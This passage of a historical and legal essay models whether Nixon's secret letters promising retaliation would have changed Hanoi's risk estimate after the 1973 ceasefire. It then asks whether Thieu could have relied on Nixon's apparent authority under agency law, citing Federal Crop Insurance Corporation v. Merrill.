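Whatever effect the letter had on Thieu, Hanoi's estimate would remain at 0.243, just below the threshold of 0.25. A private promise could therefore encourage Thieu to sign, and his generals to count on American aircraft after an attack, without making an attack less likely. This assumes that Hanoi had not obtained the letters through spies.

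Although the letters were secret, Hanoi had heard Nixon's public warnings. According to extracts that the White House (1975) gave reporters, he told Congress in May 1973: "We have told Hanoi, privately and publicly, that we will not tolerate violations". These warnings explain why Hanoi's starting estimate might have been as high as 0.3 or even 0.6. But Hanoi could see that Nixon had not bombed the supply routes in March or April, which gave it a reason to discount what he said. Publishing the letters might have raised its estimate a little by showing that he had also given his word to an ally.

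In an August 1974 conversation published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Saigon's ambassador that Hanoi would be restrained over the next year because it always worried that a new president "may do something crazy". In the model, that worry would raise *w*, but with the ban in place, even a value of 1 would bring the probability of retaliation to only 0.09. North Vietnam attacked Phuoc Long four months after the conversation.

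Kissinger also told the ambassador that in April 1973 "we had every intention of bombing in the North". This is weak evidence of what Nixon would have done, because Kissinger was trying to reassure an anxious ally and the plans he discussed that month mostly concerned Laos and South Vietnam.

### Could Thieu have relied on Nixon's apparent authority?

Under ordinary agency law, an agent can sometimes bind a principal without permission when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If a company appoints a purchasing manager, for example, a supplier may be able to enforce an order he places even if the company had privately told him not to spend so much. The company remains bound even if he later leaves.

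Thieu could have pointed to good evidence of Nixon's authority. Nixon was head of state and commander in chief, Congress had funded the war throughout his first term, and he had bombed the North in December 1972 on his own orders. By that reasoning, a promise he made on behalf of the United States would still have bound it after he left office.

Thieu could not easily claim that Nixon had misled him about aid, because Nixon had repeatedly warned him that Congress might refuse to fund it, even in the letter that promised "full force". Thieu therefore had a stronger case for relying on Nixon's authority to bomb than on his authority to provide aid, but even that case weakened once Congress publicly banned the bombing.

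American courts are also much less willing to apply apparent authority to the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), local representatives of a government insurer told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat would be covered. The regulations excluded reseeded wheat, so the insurer refused to pay when drought destroyed the crop. The Supreme Court ruled five to four against the farmers, holding that people who deal with the government must check whether its officials have the authority they claim. This protected public money by leaving the farmers with the loss from the officials' mistake. International law is more favourable to a foreign state that relies on a president's word.

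A principal can also ratify an unauthorised promise later, but only if it knows the important facts. Congress did not know them when it passed the funding ban. In April 1975 Jackson complained, according to the Press, that Americans had not been told about "the commitments made in their name". Ford's message of August 1974 could not ratify a promise of money on Congress's behalf.

In private law, an agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other party himself, unless that party knew he lacked the authority. Under this rule, Thieu would have had no personal claim against Nixon, who had told him about Congress's power over the money.
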